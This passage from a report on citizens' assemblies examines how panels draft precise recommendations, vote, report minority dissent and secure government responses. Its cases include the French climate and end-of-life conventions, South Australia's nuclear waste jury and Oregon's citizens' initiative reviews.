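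The Camden trial used several tools on a real policy question, with a delivery budget of £31,500 excluding staff time. Most of the tools were disappointing. Remesh, the survey platform that gathered residents' first ideas, could also predict how people would vote on ideas they had not seen, but the council did not use the predictions because the provider had not resolved its technical questions. PSi, which put members into audio-only discussion rooms and ranked their ideas, was supposed to reduce the need for facilitators. It still needed some human facilitation, and staff had to check its AI analysis by hand. It also worked poorly with a list of 71 ideas, because each member saw only some of them and the software eliminated the least popular after every round.

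The third tool, KnowMore, used generative AI to answer members' questions from a fixed set of trusted documents. Members might have learned from it what the council was already doing, but hardly anyone used it. Some said they lacked the time, and others did not find it useful or did not think to use it.

The council returned to Zoom for the final sessions, with expert presentations and small-group discussions. Over 12 hours, 30 members wrote what they expected of individuals, the community, care workers, the council and central government. Each set of expectations received between 83% and 97% support, and 93% of members thought the outcome fairly reflected their discussions. The council says it still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person.

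In these tests, the researchers and organisers recorded endorsement, accuracy, consensus, participation or satisfaction, but not whether the results were actionable. Camden did ask members to complete the sentence "We will know this expectation has been met if", but it wanted them to describe what success "looks and feels like", and feelings are hard to check. A better test would give officials the recommendations from groups with and without an AI facilitator, and ask them who has to do what, and by when. Dong and colleagues' method could then show whether the officials agree on what each recommendation requires in particular cases.

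## Writing recommendations that can be carried out

A panel ends its discussion with notes, half-finished ideas and perhaps a few phrases that everyone likes. Somebody then has to turn these into sentences that a recipient can act on. Whoever writes them can easily change what the members meant, but members who get no help may produce text that no official can use.

Lay members of Danish consensus conferences wrote their own reports, but members of Climate Assembly UK did not. Its 550-page report was a synthesis of their positions, according to *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Duvic-Paoli, 2022), a legal study of the first three national climate assemblies. *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from CAST, a research centre in Cardiff, points out that both arrangements have drawbacks. If experts draft and members react, the proposals are relevant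 to policy but leave less room for members' own ideas. Proposals that members write from scratch can be generic or unworkable.

The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate tried to combine citizens' ideas with legal expertise. Members supplied the ideas, and a group of lawyers and officials turned them into draft law.

### Drafting at the French climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that a planned rise in the carbon tax had helped to start. Its members had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who belonged to a group of 30 social scientists observing the convention, describe the process in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*. Recruiters contacted 11,400 people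 through random telephone numbers and filled quotas for traits such as age, schooling and region. Officially, 159 people took part, though the number usually given is 150, and 104 of them attended every session. They met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, with two more online during the COVID-19 lockdown. The first budget was €4.5 million and the final cost was €6.7 million.

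Organisers assigned members by lot to five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. The groups had preliminary proposals by the third session, in November, seven months before the final vote. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the proposals, technical advisers assessed them and legal advisers reworded them. Members then revised the reworded text at the next session. After the sixth session, any member could suggest an amendment to any group's proposals, and amendments with at least 20 supporters went to a vote.

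The legal group did most of its formal drafting after that session. It explained its approach in the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique pour réaliser la transcription juridique* (2020), which lists ten people, although Giraudet and colleagues count six. The coordinator came from the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on draft laws, and the others included a law lecturer and an official from the environment ministry.

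If a proposal needed only a few words changed in an existing law, the group wrote a nearly final text with the deletions and additions marked. If members had not settled a date or a tax rate, it put one in square brackets to show how the law might work. When a proposal lacked detail, it sometimes offered several versions. It warned members when a proposal conflicted with the constitution or EU law, when existing law already did what they wanted, and when a starting date looked unrealistic. It gave no opinion on whether a proposal was wise or easy to carry out.

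Many of the convention's proposals never became draft law. Members told an Assemblée nationale committee that 20 of the food group's 42 measures came with proposed legislative text. Some other proposals concerned France's position in international negotiations. Others, such as standard parts to make goods easier to repair, needed technical rules that nobody could write without consulting manufacturers. The legal group thought some proposals would achieve more as guidance to officials than as a few lines in a legal code.

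Giraudet and colleagues conclude that members kept full responsibility for the output, although experts influenced it. The legal group admitted that it sometimes kept the intention of a measure but dropped the wording, because the original could not fit into French law. The researchers also saw experts push some measures and dismiss others, and facilitators did not always step in. But members adopted some ideas that differed from what most experts had suggested, such as a lower speed limit on motorways. In a survey at the last session, they credited the legal and technical advisers with clarifying their intentions more than twice as often as with proposing measures they hadn't thought of. The researchers' conclusion may still be a little generous, since a typical member had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures.

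Few panels can afford ten legal drafters, but the order of work is easy to copy. If members have a rough draft by the middle of the process, officials and lawyers can comment at least twice before the end. They should comment in writing and separate legal or factual problems from policy preferences. Members can then compare their wording with the proposed change, read the reason for it, and accept or refuse it. After members approve the final text, nobody else should edit it.

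### Goals, measures and details

Lawyers can only draft what members have decided, so organisers need a way to spot what members have left undecided. The most useful tool for this is the framework in *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics*, the December 2025 study of Polish assemblies. Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska asked interviewees to pick the best and worst recommendations and explain why, then combined the answers with earlier research on policy advice. The framework has 32 core categories in five groups, which cover a recommendation's fit with the remit, its function, the type of action, who and what it affects, and its wording.

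The categories for function are the most helpful to someone drafting a recommendation. A recommendation can set a goal, propose a measure for reaching it, specify how to carry out the measure, or do all three. For a city with too much traffic, fewer car journeys would be a goal. Ticket prices that encourage people to use public transport, an example from Rzeszów, are a measure. The choice of districts where the new prices apply first would be an implementation detail.

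The researchers' test of precision checks each part of a recommendation separately for either a clear action or a goal that specifies who, what and when. A recommendation scores 1 if every part passes, 0.5 if only some do and 0 if none do. An exact measure attached to a vague goal therefore scores 0.5, and the drafter needs to fix only the goal.

The two researchers agreed 86% of the time on whether a recommendation contained a measure, 78% on whether it contained a goal and 72% on whether it contained implementation details. If specialists disagree this often, a panel should not rely on one facilitator to decide whether a draft is clear. A couple of officials who did not attend the meetings could each write down what they think the draft requires, and panel members could compare the answers.

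The framework also needs to change before a technology panel uses it. Under it, only public authorities count as recipients, and a recommendation to anyone else is a "wishful guideline". That makes sense for a Polish city, but a company can also agree in advance to respond to a panel's recommendations.

### A checklist and an example

A drafter can turn the framework into questions about each recommendation. The questions about reasons and costs go beyond the framework's test of precision, but the answers help a recipient who has to defend a decision or find another way to reach the same end.

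- Recipient: which body should act, and does it have the power to?
- Action: what should it do? "Publish", "ban" and "fund" are easier to act on than "promote" or "take into account".
- Scope: whom or what does the action cover, and what does it leave out?
- Deadline: when should the action be complete, and why then?
- Reason: what problem do members want to solve?
- Accepted cost: who will pay or lose something, and do members still want the action?
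- Check: what could an outsider look at after the deadline to see whether the recipient had acted?

Panels easily skip the question about cost. The French members voted on 78 ways of paying for their proposals and approved 75, which suggests they were mostly not choosing between them. Their technical advisers estimated that the whole package would cost around €6 billion a year.

The following illustration is invented. A panel on policing has agreed that "The police should use facial recognition responsibly." The facilitator and members might improve the sentence like this:

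1. The facilitator asks what irresponsible use would look like. Members describe software that scans a crowd, mistakes a passer-by for a suspect and leads officers to stop the wrong person. This is the reason, and it was missing from the sentence.
2. Nobody in the room knows how often this happens, so members decide to ask for figures. They choose a recipient and an action: "The interior ministry should require police forces to publish how often facial recognition leads them to stop the wrong person."
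3. A lawyer mentions that forces also use the software to search stored photographs. Members are worried only about live scanning in public places, so they limit the scope to that.
4. Members want the first figures by March 2029. They put the date in square brackets until an official confirms that forces can collect a full year of data by then.
5. A police officer estimates that recording each stop will take ten minutes. Members accept this cost.
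6. Someone asks how the public would know if a force published nothing. Members add a list of the forces that have failed to report.

A finished recommendation might read, "The interior ministry should require every police force that uses live facial recognition in public places to publish how many people it stopped because of a match and how many of them were the wrong person. Forces should publish these figures by 31 March 2029 and every year after that, and the ministry should name any force that fails to publish them. People stopped by mistake deserve to know how common such mistakes are. We accept that officers will spend time recording stops."

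This version is longer and covers much less than "responsibly" did. Some members may have agreed to the original because they wanted no facial recognition at protests, and the new text doesn't mention protests. The facilitator should ask what else people had in mind, and put a protest ban to the panel as a separate recommendation. If the drafter chooses one meaning, the text becomes precise but leaves out what other members meant.

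### What happened to the 149 proposals

The French members had a strong reason to be precise. Macron had promised that their legislative and regulatory proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation, in the words of CESE, the advisory council that hosted the convention. In January 2020 he told members that he would pass on legal texts as written if they complied with the constitution, but that if members gave him only an idea, somebody else would have to work it out, and there would be a filter.

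In June 2020 members approved 149 measures and rejected only a proposal to shorten the working week from 35 hours to 28. They approved the whole report with 95% of the votes cast (Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2020)). A week later Macron accepted 146 of the measures. He refused a new sentence in the preamble to the constitution, a 4% tax on company dividends and the cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h.

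The other 146 were changed too. Duvic-Paoli explains that the convention had produced a mixture of legal drafts and broader aims, rather than a bill that could go straight to parliament. Ministers took over the writing. That December, Macron said that discussing a proposal and setting it aside for good reasons did not count as filtering. Members had asked the government to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but its plan set the limit at two and a half.

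The government published its climate bill in February 2021. Members returned for an eighth session that month and rated the government's response to their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average, though about 20 of them seem to have given zero to almost everything in protest. Parliament received more than 7,000 amendments and passed the law in July. The planned referendum on adding climate and biodiversity to Article 1 of the constitution never took place because Macron could not get the parliamentary support it needed.

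Counts of what happened to the proposals differ widely. Early in 2021 the government listed 75 measures as implemented and 71 as under way, according to Natura Sciences. Those were all 146 that Macron had accepted, so by this count none had failed. That June, *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) counted 10% of the proposals as accepted without changes, 37% as modified or watered down, and 53% as rejected.

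The most useful count is in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), which found that 20% of the recommendations had been implemented and another 51% implemented in modified form. Some of the improvement since 2021 is presumably because the law had not yet passed when Courant wrote. But "modified" covers a wide range, and a rule on flights with a much lower threshold could count as a modest success or as a defeat. These figures also measure congruence, meaning a match between advice and policy, rather than influence. The Leuphana team's count of 48 recommendations that changed a decision is a better guide to influence. Still, Averchenkova and colleagues found that several recommendations were not part of established political debate before the convention, which makes it harder to dismiss the matches as coincidence.

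### Did detail make the difference?

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government responded more to detailed recommendations and gave priority to incentives over regulation. The preference for incentives may be awkward for panels, because a study of eleven European assemblies found that citizens proposed regulation more often than governments did in their own plans (Lage and colleagues, 2023, cited in *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics*).

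More detail would not necessarily have saved more of the French proposals, although Macron had said it would. A ready-made text does save a willing ministry some work, but the detailed proposals also differed from the vague ones in other ways. The legal group was told to start with the simplest measures and those that would cut emissions most, and it could write a nearly finished text only where a small change in the law was enough. Small changes are also easier to adopt. Some of the detail came from experts, and the measures on buildings strongly reflected their views, so a ministry might have welcomed those measures even in vaguer form. And if the incentives were described more fully than the regulations, the preferences for detail and for incentives that Averchenkova and colleagues found could partly be the same preference.

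The three proposals that Macron vetoed show that precise recommendations can still be rejected. One gave an exact speed, another an exact tax rate and the third the exact words to add to the constitution. It was clear what the proposals required, and Macron objected to those requirements. The earlier finding from Scotland, where clear recommendations fared no better than others, is another reason not to expect too much from precision.

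Researchers also find it easier to recognise success when a recommendation is detailed. Gąsiorowska (2023) found in *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens’ Assemblies* that the city of Gdańsk had implemented about 75% of its assemblies' recommendations. She could not tell whether almost a quarter had been implemented, mainly because they were too general, so very few had clearly not been carried out. This doesn't show that precise recommendations do better, because precision mostly affected whether she could assess them. Some of the general ones had given officials a direction for more concrete decisions. At least 11% of all the recommendations had gone ahead for reasons other than the assemblies, such as national law or pressure from interest groups.

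Szymaniak-Arnesen's *Does the Formulation of Citizens' Assemblies' Proposals Matter for Their Implementation?* compares the wording of 210 recommendations from four Polish climate assemblies with official reports on what cities did about them. According to the study, nobody had yet verified the link between wording and influence. Even a strong correlation between detail and implementation would not show whether officials liked the detail or the proposals that happened to have it. A better test would give some officials a general version of a proposal and similar officials a detailed version.

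For now, the better-supported reason for detail is that it lets people see what the recipient changes. The Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Analyse juridique PJL* (2021), prepared by the French legal group for the members' last session, compares the government's bill with the group's own drafts, measure by measure, and notes where the terms differ and what legal effect each difference has. If members had asked only for "fewer unnecessary flights", the government could have presented its two-and-a-half-hour limit as what they wanted.

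### Lists that do not fit together

Recommendations that each pass the checklist can still make little sense together. Duvic-Paoli traces this problem to the way climate assemblies split into topic groups. The French groups almost entirely controlled the proposals on their own subjects, and the full convention debated those proposals only briefly and late. Observers noticed that the groups had also split informally into smaller ones that worked on separate proposals. Members in France and Ireland paid little attention to how their recommendations affected one another.

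Groups that draft separately may not notice when their proposals conflict. The housing proposals included compulsory renovation of buildings by 2040, which would need a great deal of labour, and the proposed 28-hour week could have made that labour harder to find. Members voted the shorter week down, many of them because they thought it unrealistic.

Subjects that belong to no single group can also be neglected. The convention said little about energy supply, including nuclear power, because organisers had based the groups on the uses of energy. A "squad" drawn from all five groups took on shared questions such as energy and funding. Other members objected that it took the most active people away from their groups, and the organisers disbanded it after the fourth session.

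The research institute IDDRI disagrees with this criticism and calls the 149 proposals a "very coherent action plan", though its director sat on the legal drafting group, so the institute was not a detached judge. The two views are also less opposed than they look. Members did regard the proposals as a package, because no single measure would be enough to meet the target. Duvic-Paoli objects that nobody had worked out whether the measures interfered with one another. Nobody had calculated their combined effect on emissions either, and members received only rough ratings of the individual measures, days before the final vote.

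A panel that has to split into topic groups should set aside time for a joint reading while the text can still change. New groups, each with a member from every topic group, could read the complete draft and mark duplicates, conflicts and proposals that rely on the same money. The panel can then decide which recommendations take priority. Otherwise the recipient will decide, or will keep the panel's division by topic, as the French government did when it arranged its climate law by the convention's topics.

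### Should citizens leave the means to officials?

Some people think this drafting is a mistake. Lay members can say what they value and fear, but a few weekends won't teach them the legal code or the budget. Officials know both and have to make the policy work. On this view, a panel should state its values and let officials choose the means.

Duvic-Paoli's study contrasts two models that roughly match the two sides. In Ireland and the UK, governments used assemblies to learn what informed citizens would prefer. France gave assembly members a more direct part in making law. Carnegie Endowment (2020) similarly describes the French convention as a political chamber and the British assembly as a source of information for such a chamber.

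The Irish assembly is the best argument for letting others decide how to carry out recommendations. In one of its 13 climate recommendations, it asked the state to take "a leadership role" and gave examples, such as insulating public buildings, but no targets. A parliamentary committee spent six months on the assembly's report and produced 42 priority recommendations of its own, and the government followed with a plan of 183 actions. The members' broad message was enough to start this work, but the plan left out their proposals on food waste and on ending peat extraction. Duvic-Paoli finds it hard to say whether Irish policy would have been any different without the assembly. In Britain, where no committee had agreed to turn the advice into a programme, the government treated the British assembly's findings as evidence about public attitudes. It pointed out where its plans matched the findings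 and did not address some of the findings that conflicted with its plans.

The objection also holds only if values and means are easy to separate. The yellow vest protests began over the carbon tax, which is a means, and over who would have to pay it. At the convention's first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. Some members later interrupted a session on it, saying that they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never returned to the subject. By the end, 57% of those voting backed waiting five years before discussing an increase, though they still wanted to cut emissions. A panel asked only for its values would have told Macron that the climate matters and that policy should be fair, which the prime minister had already written into the remit.

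Members therefore need to decide who pays under a measure, who is exempt and how much inconvenience is acceptable, even though these decisions can look technical. Setting the limit in hours for domestic flights, for example, means deciding how much longer people should have to travel to lower emissions, and lay members are as entitled to an opinion on that as any official. Officials are better placed to work out which routes the limit covers and which law to amend. They can bring that text back to members before the final vote, noting anything that would change who pays or is inconvenienced.

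## Voting and reporting disagreement

Once members have a draft, they must decide which parts to issue as the panel's advice. The decision rule affects the wording as well as the result. If one member can block a sentence, the drafters must remove whatever anyone dislikes. If 21 votes out of 40 are enough, they can keep a sharp sentence and ignore the other 19 members.

Organisers mostly choose between four rules. Full consensus, the normal aim of a Danish consensus conference, requires everyone to accept the text. A supermajority rule requires a share well above half. newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* recommends 80% for a jury's final decision, but adds that juries rarely need to vote. A simple majority requires more than half. Under a ranking rule, members rank several options, which shows whether most of them could accept an option that few put first.

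### One panel under four rules

An earlier example had three people disagreeing about how hospitals should report their AI's errors. Suppose that a panel of 40 now faces the same choice. The strictest option is to publish the errors every month, the next is to publish them once a year, and the mildest is to send the figures only to a regulator. In this invented case, members rank the options like this:

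| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Monthly | Yearly | Regulator only |
| 10 | Yearly | Monthly | Regulator only |
| 7 | Yearly | Regulator only | Monthly |
| 11 | Regulator only | Yearly | Monthly |

Under full consensus, the 11 members who prefer reporting to the regulator reject publication, and the 12 who want monthly figures refuse to keep them from the public. The panel is left with "Hospitals should be open about how well their AI performs." Dong and colleagues found that vague wording doesn't reliably win people over, but it is hard to keep a recommendation specific when every member has a veto.

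Publication in some form has the support of 29 of the 40 members, or 73%. An 80% rule requires 32 votes, so the panel must either drop the recommendation or win three more votes by changing it, perhaps by exempting small hospitals or delaying the first figures by a year. Such a change may improve the text if it answers a real objection, but it also gives the last three holdouts more bargaining power than anyone else on the panel. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires only 27 votes, the recommendation would pass unchanged. Organisers should therefore set the threshold before anyone knows how members will vote.

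A simple majority also passes publication, by 29 to 11. This rule's weakness is that the result can depend on which options the organisers put to the vote. If they had offered only monthly publication and the regulator, monthly publication would have won by 22 to 18, even though 28 of the 40 members would have preferred yearly figures.

With rankings, organisers can compare every pair of options. Yearly publication beats monthly by 28 to 12 and the regulator by 29 to 11. If each member had simply picked a favourite, yearly would have led with 17 votes and looked like the choice of a minority. (Some ranked systems start by eliminating the option with the fewest first choices, which can knock out a compromise that most people would accept. Comparing pairs avoids this.)

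The panel could then report: "By 29 votes to 11, we recommend that hospitals publish their AI's errors. We preferred yearly to monthly figures by 28 to 12. The 11 members who opposed publication fear that hospitals will look less hard for errors if each one may end up in the news. Eight of them would accept publication if a two-year trial showed that hospitals still recorded as many errors as before." A health minister who reads this knows that a firm majority supports publication, why the others object, and what evidence might persuade most of them.

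### South Australia's nuclear waste jury

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia pursue a disposal facility for high-level nuclear waste from other countries. A first citizens' jury of about 50 people met in July and identified this proposal as the most significant part of the commission's report. A second jury had 350 members according to its own report, but 328 according to *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, a review by Carson, newDemocracy's research director. It met for six days over three weekends, heard more than 100 witnesses and reported on 6 November.

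The jurors were asked under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste. About two thirds did not want to pursue the plan under any circumstances. The other third would have pursued it under the circumstances set out in the report, and also complained of selection bias. An expert witness who had long supported citizens' forums made a similar charge in InDaily's *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (2016).

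The plan appealed mainly because the royal commission had estimated that the industry could earn $100 billion more than it cost (InDaily, *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*). Weatherill, the premier who had set up the jury, told the state parliament that distrust was the common theme of the jury's economic objections (*Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*, 2016). Jurors trusted neither the commission's modelling nor the government's ability to build and run the facility. Some of the disagreement was therefore about facts, and an independent check of the modelling might have changed people's minds in either direction. It would have done little about the distrust that Aboriginal South Australians felt after their history with the nuclear industry, and the other jurors gave that distrust great weight.

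newDemocracy oversaw the jury, and Carson is frank about its problems. On the fourth day, small groups wrote down the best arguments for and against, sorted them into themes and drafted a page on each, which worked well. But the next day ran late and cut into the time for writing. A faction of jurors had also begun to put red dots on their name tags to signify "no", and newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated.

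Activists don't explain the result very well. Only about 5% of the 328 jurors, or some 16 people, held strong views on nuclear waste, a share in line with the wider population, and the majority had more than 200. The red dots may have discouraged some jurors from speaking or changing their minds, but Carson also criticises government publicity that seemed to be promoting the plan, which gave jurors a reason for distrust unrelated to the activists.

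Within days, opposition leader Steven Marshall withdrew his party's support for the plan. In InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016), one disappointed observer concluded that the opposition and the jury had together killed it. On 15 November, Premier Weatherill told parliament that the jury opposed the proposal "in its current form", a milder position than two thirds of the jurors had taken. He contrasted the verdict with a survey of 4,000 residents, in which 43% supported pursuing a facility and 37% opposed it, and proposed a referendum if the opposition restored its support. A local Aboriginal community would have had a final veto. In June 2017 Weatherill declared the plan dead, citing the lack of bipartisan support. Because the opposition withdrew so soon after the verdict, nobody can say how much the jury alone contributed to the plan's failure.

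### Arguments from both sides in Oregon

In 2014 Oregon voters had to decide on Measure 92, which would have required labels on GM food. The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), which writes for voters, gave a panel of 20 voters three and a half days to study the measure. Eleven panelists opposed it and nine supported it. Each side published five reasons under a heading that gave the number of panelists on that side.

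Supporters argued that labels would give shoppers more control, that American producers already labelled GM food sold in 64 other countries, and that questions remained about long-term health effects. Opponents objected that the labels wouldn't show which ingredients were modified or how much of the product they made up. They added that meat and dairy from animals raised on GM feed would carry no label, and that shoppers could already look for "organic" or "non-GMO" labels.

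Most of the opponents' reasons were about how this measure worked, not whether people had a right to know. The panel also published ten key findings that a supermajority agreed on. One was that GM salmon should carry a label if sold, so some of the 11 opponents must have voted for that finding. A legislator could have concluded that a better-drafted measure might win a few of them over, though the panel did not record whether it would.

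That same year a panel of 20 in Colorado considered a very similar proposal and split 11 to 9 in favour. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because if informed voters were evenly divided, two random panels of 20 would reach opposite majorities about a third of the time. Since the counts were published, readers can at least see that the lead was only two votes and avoid making much of it.

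Some panels have not reported how many members agreed with each side. In Jackson County, Oregon, a panel listed the main arguments for and against a proposed ban on growing GM crops without giving these counts. In Phoenix, Arizona, a supermajority of a panel on pensions approved both the supporting and opposing statements. Leaving out the counts suits a panel whose members want to explain a choice without recommending either answer. But a panel advising a government should publish them, because an official needs to know whether an objection comes from two people or from nearly half the members.

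Oregon's voters rejected Measure 92 by such a small margin, initially 802 votes, that the state held a recount, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 92, Mandatory Labeling of GMOs Initiative (2014)*. For the earlier Oregon reviews of 2010 and 2012, Colorado State University's *Researcher* reports that about half of Oregonians said they used a panel's statement when they voted, and two thirds of those found it helpful. The 2014 panel could have changed the result of such a close vote, but so could many other factors. The figures also don't separate the effect of the majority's reasons from that of the minority's.

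### France's convention on the end of life

Members of France's 2023 convention on the end of life reported their disagreements in unusual detail, although their topic was not technology. From December 2022 to April 2023, 184 people met for 27 days and heard nearly 60 experts and public figures. The prime minister had asked whether the country's arrangements for the end of life suited the situations people face or needed to change. The hardest issue was whether to allow assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it to them.

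According to the convention's report, published by CESE, the advisory council that had also hosted the climate convention, 76% of members wanted to allow some form of assistance in dying and 23% did not. In a separate vote, members chose the form they thought most suitable:

| Answer | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Assisted suicide or euthanasia, as the patient chooses | 40% |
| Assisted suicide, with euthanasia as an exception | 28% |
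| Opposed to any assistance in dying | 18% |
| Assisted suicide only | 10% |
| Euthanasia only | 3% |
| Abstained | 1% |

No single form had a majority. The members added the top two, at 40% and 28%, and reported that 68% wanted to combine assisted suicide and euthanasia. That total is fair, but it hides a disagreement, since some of the 28% wanted euthanasia to be rare so that medical staff would be less involved. Because members could pick only one answer, the vote also doesn't show how many of the 40% would have accepted the narrower version.

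Members of the convention also wrote 19 detailed models of who should have access to what, and the whole convention scored each model out of five. One model allowed only assisted suicide, for adults with an incurable disease, a limited time to live and physical suffering that doctors could not relieve. It scored 3.26, although only 10% had picked "assisted suicide only" as the best form. An option that few people consider best can evidently be tolerable to many more.

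The wording of a question also changed how large the opposition looked. When members voted on whether access should have conditions, only 14% ticked the box for opposing access altogether, compared with 23% on the direct question. Some opponents apparently preferred to help limit a law they didn't want. A minister who saw only the 14% would underestimate the opposition, so a panel should ask the basic yes-or-no question separately and report its result first.

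The report gave the minority plenty of room to explain its position, with about four pages for five arguments against assistance in dying and about three pages for seven arguments in favor. Opponents argued that the existing law on palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure, would be enough if doctors and patients knew it and hospitals applied it fully. They feared pressure on disabled and dependent people, harm to an overstretched health system, and a gradual loosening of a new law's conditions. Some members treated these arguments as points to watch if the law did change, which makes them useful even to a government that disagrees with the minority.

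Eight opinion groups then wrote their own sections. The group that opposed any change also described what had influenced some of its members, many of whom had arrived undecided. They cited foreign examples that had not convinced them, the testimony of medical staff who did not want to end lives, and some of the other side's arguments, especially about minors, which had alienated them.

Members finally voted on the report as a whole, and CESE gives the result as 92% in favour, 3% against and 5% abstaining. Well over half of those who opposed assistance in dying must therefore have approved a report whose best-known conclusion they rejected. The 65 proposals for better end-of-life care, which the convention wanted whether or not the law changed, probably helped. But it seems unlikely that so many opponents would have voted for the report if it had left out their arguments.

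The report as a whole cleared newDemocracy's 80% threshold, but the 76% vote for assistance in dying and the 68% vote for combining its two forms did not. The 59.5% vote that decided the future of two reactors in South Korea also fell short. Applied strictly, the threshold would have left the South Australian jury without a decision, even though two thirds of its members agreed on one. A high threshold makes sense while members can still improve a text by discussing it. When people have thought hard about a yes-or-no question and still disagree, publishing the vote with each side's own explanation is more informative.

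### How to produce a minority report

The best time to invite a minority report is after a trial vote on the first full draft. By then, members know where they disagree, and the majority can still change the text in response. Organisers should mention the option on the first day, so that it doesn't look like a favour to the losing side, and reserve time for the writing. South Australia's late sessions show how easily that time is lost. If dissenters have to write at home after the last meeting, only the most determined or best educated will do it.

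Any member who voted against a recommendation, or who supports it for reasons that the main text leaves out, should be able to sign a separate statement. Requiring a minimum number of signatures would keep the report short, but it would also exclude a lone member who has noticed something everyone else missed. A reasonable compromise is to allow a single dissenter two or three sentences and a group a page. On a heated subject, the report can give the number of signatories instead of their names, and members should vote in secret. Without these protections, some of the South Australian jurors who felt intimidated might have kept quiet.

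The signatories of a minority report should have the final say on its text, just as the panel does on the main report. A facilitator can help with the writing, and experts can point out factual errors in either report, but neither the majority nor the commissioner should edit the minority's text. It should appear next to the recommendation it concerns, because few busy officials will find it in an annex.

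How much space each side should get is harder to settle. In Oregon each side had five reasons, which was easy to justify with a split of 11 to 9. Another Oregon panel that year divided 14 to 5 on a proposal for open primary elections, and the five still published their own statement. Equal space can make a small minority look as big as the majority, while strictly proportional space would leave five people with a sentence or two. Equal length seems right for the main question as long as the vote count appears at the top of each statement. For minor recommendations, the count and one line of explanation are usually enough.

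Dissenters should also write down what would change their minds. "We need more evidence" is as hard to act on as a vague recommendation. A facilitator can ask what they would want measured, whose measurements they would believe, and what result would be good enough. In the hospital example, the answer was a two-year trial in which recorded errors did not fall. The French opponents explained what had already changed their minds, which helps readers understand them but is less useful to a government.

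Some dissenters will say that nothing would change their minds, perhaps because they object on principle. The report should include these answers too, so that the recipient doesn't commission research that could not settle the matter. The majority should also say what would change their minds. It is also worth asking dissenters which safeguard they would most want if the recipient went ahead anyway.

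Even with a minority report, the final text can leave out concerns that members discussed but nobody felt strongly enough to vote on. Some concerns were lost between discussion and final text on a panel about AI. Organisers should therefore keep a separate list of points that members raised but did not resolve.

### Useful warning or convenient excuse?

A minority report is useful to its recipient mainly because it gives early warning of opposition. Panel members who still object after hearing the evidence and the replies to their arguments probably have concerns that part of the public will share. A ministry can use their reasons to add a safeguard, run a trial or prepare an honest answer. It also learns which parts of the advice nobody disputed and can start on those while the argument continues. In France, 97% of panel members wanted better care at the end of life, whatever they thought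 about assistance in dying.

A recipient who dislikes the advice may use the dissent as an excuse to do nothing. In South Australia, Premier Weatherill wanted to keep the plan alive, and a third of the jury would have let him pursue it. But his statement to parliament never mentioned the minority, because the survey of 4,000 people gave him a better argument. A determined politician can usually find some reason to delay, and leaving out the minority report would remove only one. It would also expose the panel to a worse charge if a dissenter later told a journalist that the organisers had hidden the disagreement.

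Before the panel meets, organisers can agree in writing with the recipient what share of the vote will make a proposal the panel's recommendation. A minister who has accepted a two-thirds threshold can't easily dismiss a recommendation later because only 29 of 40 members voted for it. The minister can still side with the minority, but should then openly adopt its reasons and explain why they outweigh the majority's.

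No study isolates the effect of minority reports on whether governments act on recommendations. The research on Spanish town halls, Polish cities and European climate assemblies did not test it, and the Oregon surveys concern voters' use of a whole statement. Comparing panels with and without minority reports would be misleading, because dissenters are most likely to write one when the subject is divisive, and governments may be slower to act on divisive subjects anyway. A fairer test would ask similar officials what they would do next after reading the same recommendation with no mention of dissent, with the vote alone, or with the vote and the minority's reasons. For now, the case for minority reports is that they give an honest account of disagreement and that recipients can learn from them.

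## Securing a response and checking what happened

The best time to arrange a reply to a panel's report is before the panel meets, while the recipient still wants something from the organisers. A recipient can commit in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. It sends a minister to the launch. This takes an afternoon and creates no duty to read anything.
2. It promises a written reply. Denmark's government promised to treat its climate assembly's advice like that of its partnerships with major economic interests, according to Boswell, Dean and Smith (2022), in *Integrating citizen deliberation into climate governance*. Such a promise may not outlast the minister who made it.
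3. The law requires it to answer each recommendation. This duty survives a change of minister, but the recipient only has to write something. Scotland's government met its legal duty with 162 pages that mostly matched recommendations to existing or planned policies.
4. Its politicians sit on the panel. The people who will later vote on the advice hear the same evidence as everyone else, but they also gain influence over what the advice says.
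5. It agrees in advance to follow the result, as South Korea's president did over two reactors. This works only if the recipient can order every answer the panel might give. The French president made a similar promise about proposals that needed parliament's votes, and had to retreat from it in public.

Whatever the form of commitment, organisers should agree with the recipient what a reply will contain. For each recommendation, the recipient could accept it, accept it with changes, reject it or pass it to another body. It would give a reason for every answer except plain acceptance, and a date and a responsible official for everything it accepts. If it replies that it is already doing what the panel asked, it should name the policy and say when it began, a requirement that would have made it harder for Scottish officials to fill their 162-page response.

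### The Brussels committee on 5G

Brussels requires a reply to recommendations and includes politicians in the deliberation. In December 2019 the Brussels regional parliament changed its rules to allow "deliberative committees" of residents and members of parliament. *Les commissions délibératives bruxelloises*, a study written just before the first committee met, describes the rules and how parliament chose that committee's subject.

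Supporters had wanted to begin with a topic that residents proposed. A petition about opening empty housing to homeless people had 1,431 signatures, above the 1,000 required. But the region was about to adopt rules for 5G, so parliament put that subject first to let residents influence the rules. In the vote to set up the committee, 47 members were in favour and 36 abstained.

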